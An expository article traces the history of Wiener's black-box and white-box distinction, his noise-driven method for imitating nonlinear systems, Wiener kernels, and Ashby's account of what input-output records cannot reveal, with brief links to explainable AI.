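# White-box and black-box mathematical models: Wiener's distinction and its use in explainable AI

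## Where the terms "black box" and "white box" come from

A black box is a system that people study only through its inputs and outputs, without information about its internal structure. Its usual opposite is a white box. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician whose definitions later writers most often cite, used "white box" for a device that an engineer had built to a definite plan to produce a chosen output from each input. Both terms come from electrical engineering, and much of their later spread was due to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals that Wiener launched in the 1940s. "White box" can now mean any model whose workings are open to view. Sometimes it also means that the model is true to the mechanism of the thing it represents, which is a much stronger claim that Wiener did not make.

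A small electrical device is enough to fix the basic vocabulary. Picture a sealed case with two terminals on the left and two on the right. Inside, two resistors, R₁ and R₂, sit in series across the left-hand terminals, and the right-hand terminals connect to the two ends of R₂. Put a voltage V_in on the left and, so long as nothing on the right draws any real current, the voltage on the right is

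V_out = V_in × R₂ / (R₁ + R₂)

The case and its contents are the *system*. V_in is the *input* and V_out is the *output*. The equation is a *model* of the system, and R₁ and R₂ are its *parameters*. They stay fixed while the input varies, and they distinguish this case from others of the same design. If R₁ is 1,000 ohms and R₂ is 3,000 ohms, an input of 12 volts gives an output of 9 volts.

Now suppose the case stays shut. Someone with a voltmeter can try a dozen input voltages, notice that the output is always three quarters of the input, and write V_out = 0.75 × V_in. This equation predicts the output as well as the first one did, with one parameter instead of two. But resistors of 2,000 and 6,000 ohms would have produced the same readings, so nobody could tell from the equation which pair the case holds. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, whom Podnieks quotes in *Philosophy of Modeling*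 (2018), proposed in 1965 that one object is a model of another, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions about the other. By that standard both equations are models of the case, and which is better depends on the question. Both can be used to predict the output for a 20-volt input, but only the earlier equation can be used to work out how hot the first resistor gets.

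Explainable AI is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it concerns neural networks, programs in which training on examples sets the values of millions or billions of parameters. People call these networks black boxes because someone can inspect every parameter and still not see why a given input led to a given output. This differs from the older engineering sense of the term, in which the contents of the box were hidden.

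### Circuits known by their terminals

The way of thinking is older than the name. In 1921 the German engineer Franz Breisig treated circuits with two input and two output terminals purely through equations for their voltages. In present-day notation, and for a network made of nothing but resistors, such equations look like this:

V₁ = a·I₁ + b·I₂
V₂ = c·I₁ + d·I₂

Here V₁ and I₁ are the voltage and current at the left-hand pair of terminals, and V₂ and I₂ are those at the right-hand pair. For the sealed case above, a is R₁ + R₂, and b, c and d all equal R₂. Four numbers describe the network whether it has two resistors or two hundred, and an engineer needs only these to predict how it will act in a larger circuit.

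Wilhelm Cauer, another German, went further between 1926 and 1941 with a programme he called network synthesis. He worked on electrical filters, which are circuits of coils and capacitors that let through signals in one range of frequencies and hold back the rest. Cauer first specified what a filter should do to each frequency and then found the parts that would do it, whereas the more obvious method is to start from the parts and calculate their effect. His mathematics was so unusual for electrical engineers in the United States that most of them ignored it, according to an article in the magazine *Systems, Man & Cybernetics* (2015).

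Others applied the black-box label to Breisig and Cauer only later. In 1962 the circuit theorist Vitold Belevitch identified Breisig's equations as an early case of the input-output approach, and the description of Cauer's programme as black-box analysis dates from 2000. The label does not fit Cauer well, because he started with a desired relation between input and output and looked for a structure that would produce it, which is very nearly what Wiener later meant by a white box.

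### Boxes that were actually black

The entry *black box* (2020) on the etymology website Wordorigins collects newspaper and magazine uses of the term from the 1930s and early 1940s, all of which refer to a physical object with a dark casing. In 1932 the magazine *Astronautics* described the remote control of the USS *Utah*, an old battleship that the US Navy had turned into a crewless target. An operator on a nearby destroyer pressed keys on "a little black box" to make the battleship turn a full circle or blow its siren. A 1943 newspaper story credited the accuracy of the B-17 bomber's gun turrets to a small black box full of machinery, which aimed the guns while the gunner twisted a dial and pulled the trigger.

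According to the entry, these devices were black both in colour and in the sense that their users had no idea how they worked. The second sense plausibly links them to the later meaning of the term, but that link is the etymologist's interpretation, since the reporters were describing the paint.

In *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994), the historian of science Peter Galison traces the popularity of the term "black box" to the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the wartime centre of American radar research, where engineers housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled enclosures. The laboratory existed for only 62 months, as Borbach notes in *Delay*, and closed at the end of 1945. Its hardware was unfamiliar to the people who had to use it. Galison explains elsewhere that the new radars used waves about as long as ordinary radio components,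 so a wire or a capacitor acted as an antenna. The replacements were copper boxes, slits, cylinders and other hollow conductors, and the radio engineers needed physicists to work out how those shapes affected a wave. People in that position would plausibly have got used to thinking of a component in terms of what went in and what came out.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener was at MIT too, working on a different problem. In September 1940, at the height of the German air raids on Britain, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. He spent the next few years on a computing device to help gunners on the ground hit aircraft, as Najafi and Galison (2003) describe in an interview also titled *The Ontology of the Enemy*. A shell takes time to climb, so a gunner who aims at the aircraft's current position will miss. The device therefore had to use tracking data to forecast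 where the aircraft would be when the shell got there, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

When an enemy pilot swerves under fire, nobody on the ground can ask him how he decides which way to go. Wiener treated the pilot as something like a servomechanism, a machine that corrects its own course, and tried to predict the next stretch of the flight path statistically, from the regularities of many earlier ones. His method took account of the pilot's mind only through what the aircraft had done so far. According to Galison, Wiener came to see the predictor as a prototype of the enemy's mind, then of the Allied gunner's, and finally, together with feedback and black boxes, as a model for understanding the universe at large. The last step is Galison's bold thesis about Wiener's outlook. The earlier steps are easier to follow, since gunner and pilot were both parts of the same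 loop of aiming and evasion.

A letter Wiener wrote in June 1942, quoted by Galison, comes close to the later vocabulary. In it, Wiener placed his approach within communication engineering, a field in which people specify what an instrument must do between its four terminals "before anyone takes up the actual constitution of the apparatus in the box". He does not call the box black or white in that phrase. He is also describing design, as Cauer had practised it, so the contents are unstated because nobody has chosen them yet, rather than because an investigator cannot get inside a finished device.

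### Behaviour without structure

The following year, Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow, Wiener's partner on the predictor, published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a paper about the investigator's situation. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalled that he and Rosenblueth had long believed that the best areas for new science were the no-man's-lands between established fields. The 1943 paper aimed to work in one of these areas by using a single method to study animals and machines.

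They called the method "behavioristic." It examines an object's outputs and how they relate to its inputs, and leaves out what the object consists of and how its parts are organized. An output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that modifies the object in any way. They contrasted this method with a "functional" study, which mainly aims to understand the object's internal organization and treats its relations with its surroundings as incidental. They said the distinction was based on the behavioristic method's omission of structure.

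Their approach let them classify organisms and machines together. A cat that runs to where a mouse is about to be and a machine that steers toward the future position of a moving light both show active, purposeful, predictive behaviour guided by feedback. In a functional study, however, the two differ. Organisms consist mainly of colloids with large protein molecules, and machines chiefly of metal. A television receiver of the time scanned an image one point after another, at about 20 million points a second, like a retina with a single very fast cone, whereas a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and about 115 million rods working in parallel. They thought an engineer who wanted a robot that behaved roughly like an animal would build it from metal parts and vacuum tubes rather than proteins. The opposite policy, copying the animal's materials as well, leads toward a duplicate of the animal.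 "The ultimate model of a cat is of course another cat", they wrote, and nobody learns much from such a model.

The paper's best-known inference, however, departs from this method by using information about the inside of the box. If a light-seeking machine overcorrects each time it drifts off course, its swings grow until it misses the target. Similarly, when patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, lift a glass of water, their hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues tentatively proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The similarity between the two behaviours suggested faulty feedback, but linking the fault to the cerebellum required knowing which organ was damaged.

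The paper does not use the term "black box". Historians and reference works reasonably connect it with the term, because the behavioristic method is how one studies a black box. A year later, in 1944, the experimental psychologist Edwin Boring came closer to the term when he described the brain as "a mysterious box with binding posts and knobs on it". He was corresponding with Wiener about electrical models of mental functions. The historian Elizabeth Petrick reports the exchange in *Building the Black Box* (2020), her study of how cyberneticians took up the idea.

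### Closed boxes, then black ones

In October 1945 Rosenblueth and Wiener published a six-page paper, *The Role of Models in Science*. In the passage that Podnieks quotes, they start from the premise that no substantial part of the universe is simple enough for people to grasp and control as it stands. People must replace it with a model that has a similar but simpler structure. The model may be formal, such as a set of equations, or material, such as a working device. Rosenblueth and Wiener granted that such models are partial and imperfect, but held that science has no other means of understanding the world, because the human mind is finite.

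In this paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener called a box "closed" when an investigator can reach only its inputs and outputs, and they pictured scientific progress as the gradual opening of such boxes. Shalizi took the title of his introduction to the paper, *Opening a Closed Box*, from this image. "Closed" means roughly what "black" later meant, but "open" and "white" differ. An open box is the closed box with its lid off, so the investigator can see how it works. A white box, in the sense Wiener settled on later, is a separate apparatus that somebody has built, and its construction need not resemble the inside of the black box.

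The exact words "black box" had appeared in the abstract sense in engineering publications by 1949. That January, a journal published a puzzle titled *Two electrical essays: The black box* (1949). A 100-volt direct-current generator feeds a 5-ohm resistor in series with a black box that has two terminals. The meters show a current of 10 amperes, with 50 volts across the resistor and 50 volts across the box. Multiplying volts by amperes suggests that each should give off 500 watts of heat. Yet the resistor, which is rated for exactly 500 watts, runs far hotter than it should, and the box is completely cool.

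The box could contain a fast switch that is closed half the time, which would fit all of this. While the switch is closed, the full 100 volts fall across the resistor and 20 amperes flow; while it is open, nothing flows. A meter that shows averages will read 10 amperes and 50 volts. But the resistor gives off 2,000 watts half the time, or 1,000 on average, which is twice its rating, and a good switch gives off almost nothing. "Black" here means that the reader has to reason from the outside, whatever the box's colour. The temperature matters because it is one more output to reason from.

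In July of the same year, R. M. Ryder and R. J. Kircher proposed in the *Bell System Technical Journal* to treat the newly invented transistor as a black box and establish its performance by electrical measurements at its terminals. They pointed out that a circuit designer does not need to know transistor physics, since any box with the same electrical behaviour at its terminals would work equally well. The Wordorigins entry quotes them to illustrate the modern sense of the term.

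The phrase entered cybernetics shortly afterwards. In January 1951 Wiener visited the Burden Neurological Institute in England, and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote in his journal that Wiener had talked about "the problem of the black box". By Petrick's account of the note, the problem was how to feed an input to a box with unknown contents, observe the output, and from this deduce a machine with equivalent performance. The deduced machine was in effect a white box, though it was not yet called one. Ashby's 1956 textbook has a chapter on black boxes, with a theory of what an observer can learn from them.

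### The footnote of 1961

Wiener defined the two terms in a footnote on page xi of *Cybernetics*, in the preface to the second edition of 1961. Later papers often wrongly date the definitions to 1948, when the first edition appeared. In the preface, Wiener describes the first edition as the work of "some thirteen years ago", and on the same page as the definitions he cites a 1959 article and a lecture of March 3, 1959. The date matters for tracing who influenced whom, because by 1961 engineers had been writing about black boxes for at least twelve years and Ashby's chapter was five years old.

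A black box, in the footnote, is a piece of apparatus whose output depends in a definite way on the input voltage, both as it is now and as it has been in the past, while the people who study it may know nothing of the structure that does the work. Wiener's example is a network with two input and two output terminals, like the sealed case at the beginning of this section. The mention of the past widens the definition a good deal. Two resistors respond only to the voltage of the moment. Replace R₂ with a capacitor, which stores charge, and the output at time t becomes

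V_out(t) = (1/RC) ∫ e^(−(t−s)/RC) · V_in(s) ds, with s running from the distant past up to t

where R is the remaining resistance and C the capacitance. Every earlier input still counts, with a weight that fades as it recedes. If R is 1,000 ohms and C is 1,000 microfarads, the product RC is one second, and a voltage from five seconds ago has less than a hundredth of the weight of the present one. Someone who recorded only simultaneous pairs of input and output would find the same input going with different outputs and might take the box for an erratic one, when its operation is perfectly definite.

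A white box is "a similar network" in which "we have built in" a relation between input and output that was fixed in advance, following a definite structural plan. A black box is defined by what somebody knows about it and a white box by how it was made, so a single device can be both. The sealed case is a black box to the person with the voltmeter and a white box to the engineer who picked 1,000 and 3,000 ohms to get three quarters of the input. Other things fit neither definition. A trained neural network is hard to classify, because its makers have complete information about its structure, down to the last parameter, but did not plan what each parameter should be.

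The definition of a white box also does not refer to explaining a black box. Wiener used the terms to describe a procedure in which white boxes receive the same random noise as a black box and adjust themselves until together they reproduce its outputs. He remarked that the internal structure of the result "may be vastly different" from that of the original.

Wiener's footnote opens by calling the two terms "convenient and figurative expressions of not very well determined usage", and he then says what he will mean by them. Usage did vary: in January 1961 the New York *Daily News* used "the little black box" for the flight recorder from an airliner that had collided with another over Staten Island. Investigators wanted the recorder because they could open it and read what was inside.

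## How Wiener imitated a black box with white boxes

Wiener's procedure applies to devices that he called transducers. A transducer turns one function of time into another, and the past of its input completely determines its output. The sealed case with a capacitor is a transducer, and so is an amplifier. Wiener was mainly interested in non-linear transducers, whose response to two inputs added together is generally not the sum of the separate responses. For example, a box that cubes its input voltage turns 1 volt into 1 and 2 volts into 8, but it turns 3 volts into 27, not the sum of 1 and 8.

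Wiener described the procedure twice in the second edition of *Cybernetics*, in the preface and again in a new chapter on machines that learn and reproduce. It goes like this:

1. Connect one source of random electrical noise to the black box and to a bank of white boxes, whose responses the engineer already knows.
2. Multiply the output of the black box, moment by moment, by the output of one white box.
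3. Average the product over a long time.
4. Use the average as that white box's coefficient, which is the factor by which to amplify its output.
5. Repeat for every white box in the bank and add up the amplified outputs. The sum is the imitation.

The equipment only has to add, multiply and average voltages. A capacitor can do the averaging, because its voltage is proportional to the total charge that has flowed into it.

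### Noise instead of sine waves

Engineers of the time usually tested circuits with sine waves. If a sine wave of 50 cycles per second enters a linear device, one of the same frequency comes out, perhaps larger or smaller and slightly delayed. Any signal is a sum of sine waves, and a linear device responds to each one separately. A table of the change in size and the delay at each frequency therefore predicts the device's response to any signal.

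The cubing box ruins this scheme, since

(sin ωt)³ = (3 sin ωt − sin 3ωt) / 4

and so part of the output is at three times the input frequency. Two sine waves fed in together produce still more frequencies, such as twice the first plus the second, which neither would have produced alone. The table would need entries for combinations of frequencies, at every strength. Wiener recalled that when he arrived at MIT around 1920, people were trying to stretch the linear concepts to cover such devices, and he compared the result to the last stages of Ptolemaic astronomy, with its epicycles piled on epicycles.

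Wiener's solution started from the fact that an experiment gives the same result whether it begins at noon or at 12:15. Test signals should therefore come from a family that stays the same when shifted in time. Sine waves of a given frequency form such a family. They suit linear devices well because adding two of them gives another member of the family, but multiplying them does not. The set of all possible paths in Brownian motion (the random jiggling of a particle in a liquid) also stays the same when shifted in time, and averages of products are easy to calculate for it. The electrical counterpart is shot noise. A current consists of separate electrons, so it fluctuates slightly, and an amplifier can make the fluctuations as large as needed. By 1961 manufacturers were selling standardized shot-noise generators.

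Wiener called shot noise "in a sense a universal input", because sooner or later it comes close to any given curve. In his doctoral work at MIT, *A Theory of Nonlinear Systems*, Amar Bose (1956) therefore argued that if two systems respond identically to shot noise, they respond identically to any input and count as equivalent.

However, "sooner or later" can be a long time. If the noise has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 volt, it goes beyond ±4 volts about once in 16,000 independent readings, and beyond ±5 volts about once in 1.7 million. A day of testing could easily fail to reveal that a black box does something peculiar at 5 volts.

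### One long run instead of every possible input

In theory, each coefficient is an average over every input that the noise generator could produce, but nobody can try them all. Wiener relied on a property of shot noise called ergodicity, which means that, with probability one, the average over a single run approaches the average over all possible runs as the run gets longer. Roughly speaking, widely separated stretches of the noise are like fresh draws from the generator, so one long run contains a fair sample of its possible outputs.

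Not every random source is like this. For example, a generator could pick a voltage at random when switched on and then hold it forever. The average over all runs would still be well defined, but it couldn't be determined from any single run.

Bose also restricted the theory to black boxes in which inputs from far enough in the past have almost no effect on the present output. A box with a fuse fails this condition because, once a surge blows the fuse, all later averages are measured on a dead circuit.

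### Why an average gives the right coefficient

Let y be the output of the black box and h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on the outputs of the white boxes. Wiener chose the white boxes so that, when the noise drives them,

mean of h_m·h_n = 0 if m and n differ, and 1 if they are the same.

Mathematicians call such a set orthonormal. Now suppose that some combination of white boxes reproduces the black box:

y = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + c₃h₃ + …

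Multiply both sides by h_n and average. Every product on the right averages to zero except the one with h_n itself, which leaves

c_n = mean of y·h_n

This is the full justification for steps 2 to 4. If the bank is too small to reproduce y exactly, the same formula gives the combination with the smallest mean-square error, and that error equals the mean of y² minus the sum of the squared coefficients. Adding another white box later does not change the earlier coefficients.

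The cubing box makes a good test, since it has no memory and the arithmetic is short. Its input x is Gaussian with variance 1, so the averages of x², x⁴ and x⁶ are 1, 3 and 15, and odd powers average zero. For the white boxes, take the first three Hermite polynomials, scaled to have a mean square of 1:

h₁ = x
h₂ = (x² − 1)/√2
h₃ = (x³ − 3x)/√6

The coefficients of y = x³ are then

c₁ = mean of x³·x = 3
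c₂ = 0, because only odd powers appear in the product
c₃ = (15 − 3·3)/√6 = √6

and the imitation is 3x + √6·(x³ − 3x)/√6, which is exactly x³. The mean-square output is 15 units, of which h₁ accounts for 3² = 9 and h₃ for the other 6. With h₁ alone, the best imitation is the straight line 3x, and 6 of the 15 units remain unexplained.

The −3x inside h₃ removes the overlap between x and x³, whose product has a mean of 3, not 0. If an engineer used plain x and plain x³ as white boxes instead, scaling the second to x³/√15 so that its mean square is 1, the formula would give coefficients of 3 and √15. The sum would be 3x + x³, which is wrong because the procedure counts the shared part twice.

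One can keep the plain powers and separate them by solving simultaneous equations, but the equations quickly become sensitive to small errors as higher powers are included. Zabolotnii (2026), in *A Closed-Form Skew Penalty for Volterra Cross-Correlation Identification under Non-Gaussian Input*, calculates their condition number, which puts an upper limit on how much a small relative error in the data can grow in the solution. It exceeds a million by the fifth power and a billion by the sixth. Orthonormal outputs avoid this problem because each equation can be solved separately.

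### A short bank copies the test as well as the box

If the noise has variance σ² instead of 1, the best straight-line fit to the cubing box's output becomes 3σ²·x. The slope is 12 at variance 4 and 0.75 at variance ¼, although the box is the same in both cases.

This matters when someone uses the imitation on inputs unlike those used to set its coefficients. If the line 3x, fitted at variance 1, receives noise of variance ¼, its mean-square error is about 1.36, while the true output has a mean square of only about 0.23. A box that always output zero would have about one-sixth of that error. The full imitation, with h₃ included, avoids this problem because it equals x³ for every input. Only the truncated version depends on its test signal, but every practical version of the method is truncated somewhere.

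The shape of the distribution of a test signal's values matters as much as the signal's loudness. Engineers sometimes test systems with signals that take only the values −1, 0 and 1. Each of these numbers equals its own cube, so a memoryless box that cubes its input passes such a signal unchanged, just as a piece of wire would. *Best Linear Approximation of Wiener Systems Using Multilevel Signals* (2017) uses the same identity to simplify the analysis of a cubic system.

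### Adding memory

Most black boxes respond to past inputs as well as the present one, and the past of a signal is a whole curve. Wiener used Laguerre functions to reduce this curve to a list of numbers. Each function assigns weights to past inputs, and these weights eventually fade as the inputs get older. The first function is e^(−τ/2), where τ is how long ago an input occurred, so the first number is a weighted average of past inputs, much like the output of the capacitor circuit. The second is (1 − τ)e^(−τ/2), which is positive for inputs more recent than τ = 1 and negative for older ones, so the second number measures the contrast between them. Later functions change sign more often and capture finer detail. The numbers u₁, u₂, u₃, … are the Laguerre coefficients of the past, and with enough of them one can reconstruct the past as closely as one likes.

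A ladder-shaped circuit of coils and capacitors produces these numbers continuously, one at each pair of output terminals. Bose showed that when shot noise enters the ladder, the outputs are Gaussian, statistically independent and equal in variance. Each of them therefore behaves like the x of the cubing example. A white box with memory is just a product of Hermite polynomials in several Laguerre coefficients, for example

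u₁ · (u₃² − 1)/√2

which responds to a particular interaction between two features of the past. Independence ensures that all such products are orthonormal, so the formula for the coefficients still holds.

The resulting expansion is now called the Wiener series. Wiener built it one degree at a time in his 1958 lectures, *Nonlinear Problems in Random Theory*. He began with a constant, then added a first-degree term uncorrelated with every constant, then a second-degree term uncorrelated with all constants and first-degree terms, and so on. The third-degree term includes a correction that subtracts three times a certain first-degree term, just as h₃ contains −3x.

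### The bill

The number of white boxes grows quickly with the degree of the products. With 10 Laguerre coefficients, there are 286 products of total degree up to 3, counting the constant, and 3,003 of total degree up to 5. Bose got a larger count by letting the polynomial in each Laguerre coefficient take n possibilities independently, which gives n^s products for s coefficients. With four possibilities for each of 10 coefficients, there would be 1,048,576 products.

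The higher terms also need longer tests. In the cubing example, 10,000 independent readings give c₁ = 3 with a standard error of about 0.1, but c₃ ≈ 2.45 with a standard error of about 0.3, because rare large voltages dominate the average. Estimating c₃ to the same relative accuracy would take about fifteen times as many readings.

In the 1950s the immediate obstacle was hardware. Every product of polynomials required multipliers, and it was difficult to multiply two voltages accurately and at high speed over a wide range of sizes. Dennis Gabor in London had a related method that took its statistics from recorded inputs rather than shot noise. He claimed that his multiplier worked up to about 1,000 cycles per second, but Wiener was still waiting to hear how accurate it was. Bose concluded that for the time being the theory was "of greater theoretical than practical interest".

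The general design has lasted longer than the hardware. *Wiener system identification with generalized orthonormal basis functions* (2016) uses the same type of model, a bank of linear filters followed by a polynomial, and recommends it partly as a starting guess for other fitting methods.

### Letting the coefficients set themselves

So far a person reads each average off a meter and turns a dial to match. Wiener pointed out that feedback could do this instead. He did not draw the circuit in *Cybernetics*, but a simple version is easy to describe. Subtract the current imitation from the output of the black box to get an error:

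e = y − (c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …)

The circuit multiplies the error e by h_n, and the product slowly charges a capacitor whose voltage serves as c_n. While the error still contains some of h_n, the product has a non-zero average, so c_n changes. On average, its rate of change is proportional to (mean of y·h_n) − c_n, so it settles at the right value. For the cubing box, c₁ starts at 0 and climbs to 3, then keeps fluctuating slightly around 3 because the averaging time is finite.

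Wiener counted this as a kind of learning. Once the engineer connects a general-purpose white box to the black box and the noise, the white box acquires the black box's behaviour "without any intervention on our part".

### Lee and Schetzen's shortcut

Two of Wiener's colleagues at MIT found a way to avoid most of the apparatus. Lee and Schetzen (1961), in *Statistical Communication Theory*, a progress report from the laboratory where Bose had worked, dropped the Laguerre functions and used plain delays. They multiplied the output of the black box by the noise as it had been some time σ earlier, and averaged. This kind of average is a cross-correlation. If K is the power level of the noise,

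k₁(σ) = (1/K) · mean of y(t)·x(t − σ)
k₂(σ₁, σ₂) = (1/2K²) · mean of y(t)·x(t − σ₁)·x(t − σ₂)

and so on for higher degrees. The functions k₁ and k₂ are called Wiener kernels. The first describes how strongly the output depends on the input σ seconds ago, and the second describes how inputs at two different times in the past interact. (For k₂ one first subtracts any constant part of the output.)

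One example is a box that multiplies each input sample by the previous one, y(t) = x(t)·x(t − 1), where the samples are independent Gaussian values with variance 1. The first kernel is zero at every delay, so a linear analysis would find no connection between input and output. The second kernel is ½ at delays (0, 1) and (1, 0) and zero everywhere else, and those two entries together fully describe the box.

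With cross-correlation, the experimenter needed only a recording of the noise and the output, for instance on two tracks of a magnetic tape, and could do the rest on a computer. The method also gives the kernel directly at each delay, without the error from cutting off a series of Laguerre functions, although finite averaging time causes error in both methods. Lee and Schetzen (1965), in *Measurement of the Wiener Kernels of a Non-linear System by Cross-correlation*, presented it as practical and relatively simple. Most practical attempts at this kind of analysis have used it, according to *Practical nonlinear system analysis by Wiener kernel estimation in the frequency domain*.

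From the third degree upwards, raw cross-correlation can give the wrong kernel value when two delays coincide. For example, the cubing box's third kernel at delays (0, 0, 0) should be 1. The raw cross-correlation is the mean of x³·x³, or 15, and dividing by 6 gives 2.5, because the first-degree term also contributes. Lee and Schetzen thought this problem harmless, since one can measure at delays as close together as one likes. That works when the kernel is smooth, but not for the cubing box, whose third kernel is zero except where all the delays coincide. They also mentioned a solution, which is to correlate with the corrected term x³ − 3x instead of x³. The mean of x³·(x³ − 3x) is 6, and dividing by 6 gives the correct value of 1.

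### Noise in the laboratory

Physiologists took up the method because they often face real black boxes, living systems that they can stimulate and record from but cannot take apart without killing. In 1972 Panos Marmarelis and Ken-Ichi Naka applied it to a chain of nerve cells in the catfish retina. They fed a randomly varying current into cells near the start of the chain and recorded the impulses of the ganglion cells, whose fibres lead to the brain. A few years later Edward Lipson used fluctuating light to study how the fungus *Phycomyces* adjusts its growth.

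For nerve cells, the first kernel takes a simple form. A neuron's output is a series of brief impulses, or spikes, so y is 1 at a spike and 0 otherwise. The average of y(t)·x(t − σ) is therefore the firing rate times the average stimulus σ seconds before a spike. Neuroscientists call this average stimulus the spike-triggered average and use it to estimate which features of an image or a sound a neuron responds to.

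A theorem from Bussgang (1952), *Crosscorrelation Functions of Amplitude-Distorted Gaussian Signals*, also supports the physiologists. It shows that a memoryless distortion of one of two Gaussian signals changes the size of their cross-correlation but not its shape. So if a cell first filters the stimulus and then distorts the result in this way, the first kernel will have the shape of the filter, however severe the distortion.

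The cubing box's best straight line gets steeper when the noise gets louder, so a first kernel that grows with the strength of the stimulus does not by itself show that a cell has changed. The number of values also rises quickly with each kernel. With 50 delays, the first kernel has 50 values, the second has 1,275 distinct values and the third has 22,100, so experimenters have rarely gone beyond the second.

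The noise must also have the right distribution. Schetzen extended the method to Gaussian noise whose power varies with frequency in *Measurement of the Kernels of a Nonlinear System by Crosscorrelation with Gaussian Non-white Inputs*. Lopsided noise is a bigger problem. Suppose the input follows an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few very large ones, shifted to have mean 0 and scaled to variance 1. Its cube then averages 2, instead of 0 as it would for Gaussian noise. If the black box's output is x² − 1, the second-degree white box can reproduce it alone, but the first-degree one still receives a coefficient of 2, so the imitation is x² − 1 + 2x. Zabolotnii gives an exact formula for the extra error in second-degree models. This extra error is zero when the input distribution is symmetrical, but for the exponential input, the classical estimator has 32 times the expected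 squared error of one matched to the actual distribution.

### The same behaviour from different parts

If all of this went perfectly, with endless noise and as many white boxes as necessary, the result would be what Wiener called an operational equivalent of the black box, which gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The procedure also explains his remark about a vastly different internal structure, because the engineer decides the structure of the white box before connecting it to anything. It consists of a ladder circuit, followed by a set of polynomial circuits, then amplifiers and an adder. This arrangement is the same whether the black box holds a radio valve or a piece of retina, and only the coefficients are determined by the black box.

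The cubing box could consist of two multipliers in a row, the first computing x·x and the second x²·x. Its white-box equivalent contains an amplifier that produces 3x and another circuit whose output includes −3x, and the two cancel. Nothing in the black box computes 3x. If the engineer repeats the procedure on the same black box with noise of variance 4, the new white box contains 12x and −12x instead, but its total output is still x³.

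Bose regarded it as one of the theory's main achievements to show that any system in the class can be built as a linear circuit with memory followed by a non-linear circuit without memory, regardless of how the original mixes the two kinds of operation. For example, if a black box cubes its input and then smooths the result, the white box that imitates it still does the smoothing first.

Even the number of white boxes is a poor guide to the original's complexity. The version of the theory that Bose presented in 1956 multiplied the whole sum by a bell-shaped factor. A box with the output e^(−x²/2) then needs only one term, while an ordinary linear amplifier needs a very large number, most of them to cancel that factor. An engineer who counted terms would rank the amplifier as the more complicated device. Similarly, when researchers fit a readable model to the outputs of an opaque AI system,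 the model's size may be a poor guide to the system's complexity.

Wiener presented the procedure as a form of self-reproduction, in which one machine shapes another into its likeness, and asked whether this was philosophically very different from a gene acting as a template for copies of itself. He claimed that the phenomena were very similar, though not that the details were the same. But a copied gene works the same way as the original because it has the same sequence and therefore the same structure. The white box's coefficients are adjusted until its behaviour matches that of the black box, without copying the black box's structure.

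## What inputs and outputs cannot reveal about structure

Wiener's procedure copies what a black box does but leaves its structure unknown. The procedure itself could be the reason, since the engineer designs the white boxes in advance. A cleverer, more patient tester with better inputs might hope to work out what is inside. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) asked which properties of a box's contents an experimenter can discover and which are "fundamentally not discoverable".

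The problem was sometimes practical. When a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective, someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. A clinician who studies a brain-damaged patient through tests and speech is in a similar position.

### From a record to a table

Ashby's method assumes almost nothing about the box, which might have fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter chooses which actions will count as inputs and which effects as outputs, then acts on the box and records the state of both at each moment in what Ashby calls a protocol. In Ashby's example, the experimenter does nothing at 11.18, and the box hums at 240 cycles per second. At 11.19 he pushes a switch marked K, and the hum rises to 480. At 11.20 he accidentally pushes a button marked "!", and the box gets 20°C hotter. As long as he knows nothing about the box, he has no reason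 to think any method of choosing inputs is better than throwing dice. This is also a fair defence of Wiener's use of noise as an input.

The next step is to look for regularities. In Ashby's worked example, the box has two input settings, α and β, and four output readings, f, g, h and j. The protocol has 17 entries, each giving the setting and the reading at one moment. The first seven are αg, αj, αf, αf, αf, βf, βh.

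Further on, the combination αh occurs three times, and the next reading is j every time. Sorting all 16 transitions in this way produces a table of what comes next:

| Setting | After f | After g | After h | After j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | not observed | h | f |

Ashby calls this table the canonical representation of the box. The gap under g will stay empty because the box left that state at the first step and no entry in the table leads back to it. His extreme example of a box with such an inaccessible state is a new type of enemy mine that explodes during the investigation.

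If the same combination had led to different readings on different occasions, the experimenter could have looked for a missing variable. A chemist, for example, may find that a system becomes predictable once he accounts for traces of chloride. Otherwise, the experimenter could have settled for regularities in averages.

The table only rearranges the protocol. Ashby concluded that all the knowledge anyone can get from a black box comes from "re-coding the protocol; all that, and nothing more". He limited this claim to a box "of given input and output", so attaching another dial produces a longer protocol and, in his terms, a different box.

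### Different machines with the same table

Ashby compares two machines to show what a table of inputs and outputs leaves out. In the first, an axle turns a heavy wheel through a spring, and the wheel dips into a trough of liquid that slows it down. In the second, a variable voltage drives a coil, a resistor and a capacitor, and a meter adds up the current that has passed. With suitable electrical values, the two machines give the same sequence of outputs for any sequence of inputs. If the middle of each machine is covered, an observer can't tell them apart, even with an infinite number of tests.

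Such machines are isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one relabelling of states turns one machine's canonical representation into the other's. The representation therefore identifies a mechanism only "up to an isomorphism", as Ashby puts it.

It does not even settle whether two parts of a box interact. Suppose a box has two dials, x and y, whose next readings are

x′ = ½(x² + y²) + xy + y
y′ = ½(x² + y²) + xy + x

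Each dial seems to depend on the other. But the difference u = x − y and the sum v = x + y follow the rules

u′ = −u
v′ = v + v²

and neither of these depends on the other. The box could contain two interacting parts, or two independent parts followed by a stage that combines their outputs.

Inputs and outputs also leave a network's wiring uncertain. Suppose a network of relay contacts must conduct only when relays X and Y are both on. One contact from each relay, in series, works. So does a contact from X in series with two parallel branches, one closing when Y is on and the other when X is off. The second branch has no effect because it closes only when X's first contact is open. According to Ashby, the mathematician Claude Shannon had shown that any given behaviour can come from indefinitely many networks.

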